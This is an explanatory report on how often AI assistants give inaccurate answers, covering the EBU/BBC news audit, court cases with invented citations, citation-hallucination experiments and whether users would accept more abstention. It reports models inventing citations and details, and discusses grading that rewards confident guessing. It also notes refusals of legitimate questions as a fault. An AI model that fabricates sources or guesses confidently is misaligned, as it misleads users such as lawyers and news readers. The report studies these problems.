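The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger audit of general assistants, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to news questions in 14 languages. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

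At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the responses, and 81% had some problem, including minor ones. Both figures cover much more than false statements, though they are often quoted as error rates. The most common significant problem was sourcing, at 31%, which includes missing attributions. The figure closest to a hallucination rate is the 20% that The Sofia Globe's *Study* gives for major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

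Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, mostly with sourcing. If the journalists graded equal numbers of responses from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35%. The comparable share of responses with significant problems had fallen from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%, according to ASIS International.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures, which may be a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

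In OpenAI's own test on typical ChatGPT prompts, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained a major factual error. o3 made several times as many errors, although both models combined all three methods. The 4.8% can't be compared directly with the EBU's 20%, because OpenAI chose the prompts and the grading, and ordinary prompts are probably easier than questions about changing news.

The best-known evidence from medicine and customer service is a handful of incidents. *New sources of inaccuracy?* mentions an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer and Whisper, an OpenAI transcription system that invented passages in records of medical conversations.

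### Counting invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the main public list of court cases involving hallucinated material. His *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It isn't meant to cover every false citation.

The list has grown quickly. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. Later that month, *Commit or Abstain?* put the total at 2,203, with 1,264 from 2026.

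The figure of 1,598 cases by June 2026, which has circulated as a US count, is almost certainly the worldwide total. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*, an AFP story from around that time, gives 1,600 examples from 35 countries. The US count was still below 1,500 in October.

Part of the growth comes from finding old cases. The October total includes 939 from before 2026, about 230 more than the list contained at the end of 2025. The rest depends on several things at once:

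recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation that nobody removed × share that a court rules on and the list picks up

If four times as many people used AI to write filings, and half as large a share of those filings contained an invention that nobody caught before filing, the count would still double. Judges who have learned to look for invented cases will also find more of them. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that 633,000 federal civil cases were pending in 2025, but we can't use that number to calculate an error rate because it leaves out state courts and nobody knows how many of the filings involved AI.

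An experiment can measure an error rate because the total number of citations is known. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name didn't match the reference. The rate fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

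Even the lower rates add up over a long document. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If errors were independent, a document with that many citations would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one invented citation at GPT-5.1's rate, and about a 13% chance at GPT-4o's.

The rise since GPT-4o is hard to explain. The GPT-4o models had the lowest rate even though they cited the widest range of cases, and obscure cases should be harder to recall. These results cover only one company's default free models, so they don't rule out progress elsewhere.

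### What product errors say about the cause

None of this evidence shows that right-or-wrong grading caused the errors. A legal vendor may build on another company's model and add its own documents and instructions, but outsiders see only the final answer and perhaps a list of sources.

Magesh and colleagues tried to identify the causes by comparing answers with the documents each tool had retrieved. They judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and that reasoning errors contributed to 61% of those from Westlaw's tool. Some answers had several causes. In one reasoning error, Westlaw's tool attributed a statement by the defendant to the court. Right-or-wrong grading already penalises such a misreading, so this example is weak evidence for the argument that grading encourages hallucination by rewarding guesses.

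The argument better fits cases where a tool found only unsuitable documents and answered anyway, because it could have abstained. But the study didn't measure the models' confidence, so it can't show whether a tool detected that its documents were unsuitable.

### Would users accept more abstention?

Developers may also have a commercial reason to let models guess, and changing benchmarks wouldn't remove it. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, raised this objection soon after Kalai and colleagues published their preprint. He argued, according to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, that if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, users accustomed to confident answers would probably leave. Estimating uncertainty could also greatly increase costs, he said, since a system may have to compare several possible answers to each of millions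 of questions.

Xing's 30% is plausible for difficult expert questions but looks high for ordinary use. If gpt-5-thinking withheld every response behind its 4.8% error rate, plus one good response for each bad one, it would decline less than 10% of the time. A real model would miss some errors and might withhold more good responses, but in a long answer it could leave out a doubtful claim and keep the rest.

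The point about extra computation applies mainly to checks that run after the model has answered. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested takes three calls to the model, and checking legal citations can take many more. When Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors planted in legal briefs, it needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but judging by its overall score, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A model trained with a reward for abstaining can abstain in its ordinary reply, so most of the extra computation happens during training.

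Users will also probably accept more abstention when an error could do them more harm. Someone settling an argument about a film may prefer a guess. A lawyer who files an invented case risks a penalty and losing the client's trust, so "I found nothing" can be a useful answer. At least one legal vendor has used abstention as a selling point. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, advertised that its product would answer from reliable sources or not "answer at all".

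The available evidence suggests that many users tolerate errors. The comment article *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Thomson Reuters, defending its own product, says customers who tested Westlaw's tool were extremely positive even when they found inaccuracies themselves, because it saved them hours. Neither source describes users choosing between a confident assistant and one that abstains more often. Human raters' preference for confident answers supports Xing's view, but raters don't bear the consequences of a wrong answer.

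Professional users may object both to refusals of legitimate questions and to an over-confident tone. The guide that the EBU and BBC published with their news study lists both as faults.
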